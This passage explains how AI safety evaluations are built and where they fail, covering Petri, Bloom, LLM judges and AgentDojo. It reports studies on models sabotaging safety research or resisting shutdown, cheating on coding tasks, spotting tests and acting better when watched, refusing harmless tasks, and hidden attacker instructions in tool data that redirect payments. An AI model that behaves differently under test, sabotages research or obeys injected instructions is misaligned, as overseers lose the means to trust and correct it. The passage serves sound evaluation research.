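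Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and combined it with Bloom. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, includes more than 170 seeds.

### Different expansions of one instruction

The result of such a test depends on which model turns the written scenario into a conversation. Gupta and colleagues gave a model hidden instructions to become steadily more enthusiastic, then had four other models conduct conversations with it from the same scenarios. When GPT-5 conducted them, the model scored only about one point higher with the hidden instructions than without them. With the other three, the difference was about six points. A tester who used only GPT-5 would have nearly missed a trait known to be present.

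With the same models and settings, repeated sets of conversations gave similar overall rates, but individual scenarios with middling scores varied considerably between runs, much as repeated drafts of a driving scenario did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask users to report the full configuration with every result.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found that the auditor often filled gaps in the original seeds with unrealistic details. The revision added names, places and background to the seeds so that the auditor had less to invent.

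*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reduces the auditor's freedom in another way. The scenarios, written for the UK AI Security Institute, test whether a model working as a research assistant in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Each combines four factors: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research could lead to the model's own replacement, and whether the model works alone or with a user. This is close to a logical scenario with four parameters, and the researchers can change one factor at a time.

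Even then, the auditor did not always keep to the task. Some scenarios concerned ordinary research, such as improving a model's mathematics. The auditor had instructions to look for misbehaviour, and it sometimes turned this research into training a model to solve homework problems instead of giving pupils guidance. Some models refused to help, and a count of refusals would have included these cases although the researchers had intended a harmless task. In a later version, they removed the instruction to look for misbehaviour.

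### Language models as judges

In Petri and Bloom, the pass criterion is also prose, and a language model acting as judge interprets it. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge twelve versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, the judge classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. Among versions with the same structure and framing, differences in phrasing alone changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points.

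Even a perfectly consistent judge can have this problem, because repeating a judgement with the same instructions does not show what other instructions would have produced. When Gupta and colleagues had models judge a conversation five times, some Claude models almost always gave the same score, while GPT-5's scores varied more. In Anthropic's comparison of judges, GPT-5 also seemed more lenient towards models from its own developer.

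Human review can change a test's conclusion. In the sabotage tests, the judge flagged some conversations as sabotage attempts, but Souly and colleagues read a sample of them and found only false alarms. They did not confirm any sabotage by the four models they tested.

Sometimes the problem is the benchmark's standard, and better judges would not settle a disagreement among doctors about the right answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a doctor re-examine 15 disputed medical answers. The doctor always agreed with at least one of the two judges about what the answer recommended, but the care the doctor considered appropriate was within the benchmark's accepted range in only 6 of the 15 cases.

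### Scenarios that models recognize as tests

A language model may recognize a scenario as a test and behave better than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues counted how often models suggested, unprompted, that a scenario might be a test. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. The models may recognize tests more often than this, because they can do so without mentioning it.

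Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. The environment can look artificial, for example because a tool returns an implausible result. In one Petri conversation, the messages were dated 2024, which a model trained on later data could recognize as false. The task itself can also be suspicious, because few models have had a real chance to sabotage safety research. A tester can correct the dates but can't make the task ordinary without changing the test.

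Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, showed a language model a test conversation and a real one, and recorded how often it mistook the test for the real one. If it could not tell them apart, the rate would be 50%. For programming tasks that tempted a model to cheat, the rate was 4.6% with standard Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could use real standing instructions, tool definitions and program code.

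For a scenario in which a model could prevent its own shutdown, the same materials left the rate near zero. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials then raised it only to 19.3%, so the wording of the scenario mattered more here than the realism of the tools. The judge also tended to misclassify real conversations about harmful requests as tests, so even an accurate description of a rare and dangerous situation may look like a test. Souly and colleagues point out that this matters less if the model would be as likely to treat the real situation as a test.

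Making scenarios more realistic can create a new source of false passes. Anthropic's revised seeds, together with a filter for implausible messages, produced a median reduction of 47.3% in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. To achieve this, the reviewers had made the opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious and placed them later in the conversation, and some models then missed or ignored them. If a model never notices the file meant to prompt misbehaviour, the conversation ends without any and looks like a pass, as a driving test can when the planned cut-in never happens.

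Records of real use can also make tests realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reconstructs past conversations with a new model in place of the old one, while another language model simulates the tools. The simulation passed as real 49.5% of the time when it had access to information from real deployments, including past tool responses, and 11.6% of the time when it did not. Like recorded traffic, this method covers only situations close to those that have already occurred.

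It is still unclear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes conflicting results. In several studies, models that mentioned a test tended to behave more safely, but in another, adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers. Kissane and colleagues found that making tests more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. When the auditor in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) revised its messages after criticism from the model under test, concerning behaviour increased slightly in two Claude models and decreased slightly in GPT-5.5. The rate of misbehaviour in a recognizable test may therefore understate the rate in real use, by an unknown amount.

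### Fixed environments with programmed checks

The formal alternative is an environment built in code, with a program that checks the result. AgentDojo, from 2024, has 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and office work, and 629 security tests in which some of the data contain hidden instructions from an attacker. For a banking task, the checks might amount to this:

```
task completed:    rent of 1,200 paid to the landlord's account
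attack succeeded:  any payment made to account 4471
```

These checks give the same verdict every time, and anyone can read what counts as a failure. Comparisons between models are also fairer, because every model starts with the same emails and the same bank balance. Bloom cannot guarantee this in its usual mode, and Gupta and colleagues advise against it for tests that must change exactly one word or that depend on whether a program really works. Of the 40 agent safety benchmarks that Li and colleagues surveyed, 28 score with programmed rules.

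The rules detect only the failures their author anticipated. If the agent emails the customer's password to the attacker instead of making a payment, the second check records no attack. A language model reading the whole conversation would probably detect the leak. Programmed checks are also hard to write for behaviour such as flattery or subtle deception, which Bloom can test from a description. A fixed set of tests can end up in a model's training data, which may make its results less meaningful over time. Bloom can generate new scenarios instead.

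The first check is needed because an agent that does nothing passes the second, just as a parked car satisfied the badly written speed requirement. AgentDojo measures both, and GPT-4o's success rate on the ordinary tasks fell from 69% to 50% under attack. But 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety, so they may give a good score to an agent that is merely incompetent.

Exact checks do not make the benchmarks rank models consistently either. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks, two of which use programmed rules. Agreement among the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some disagreement is to be expected because the benchmarks cover different risks. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests from its user may still obey instructions hidden in an email.

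Some newer systems combine the two approaches. A language model that simulates tools has to track every change, and *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites work in which predictions became less accurate as the number of linked changes grew. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) therefore converts each scenario into a list of tools and uses ordinary code to track their state, so that a file the agent deletes stays deleted.

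Code that simulates a tool still has to behave like the real one. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checks this by restoring the situation from a recorded use of the real tool and comparing the two tools' responses. Simulated tools based only on written documentation returned generic error messages, while those based on observed behaviour reproduced the specific error codes and formats an agent would encounter in use.
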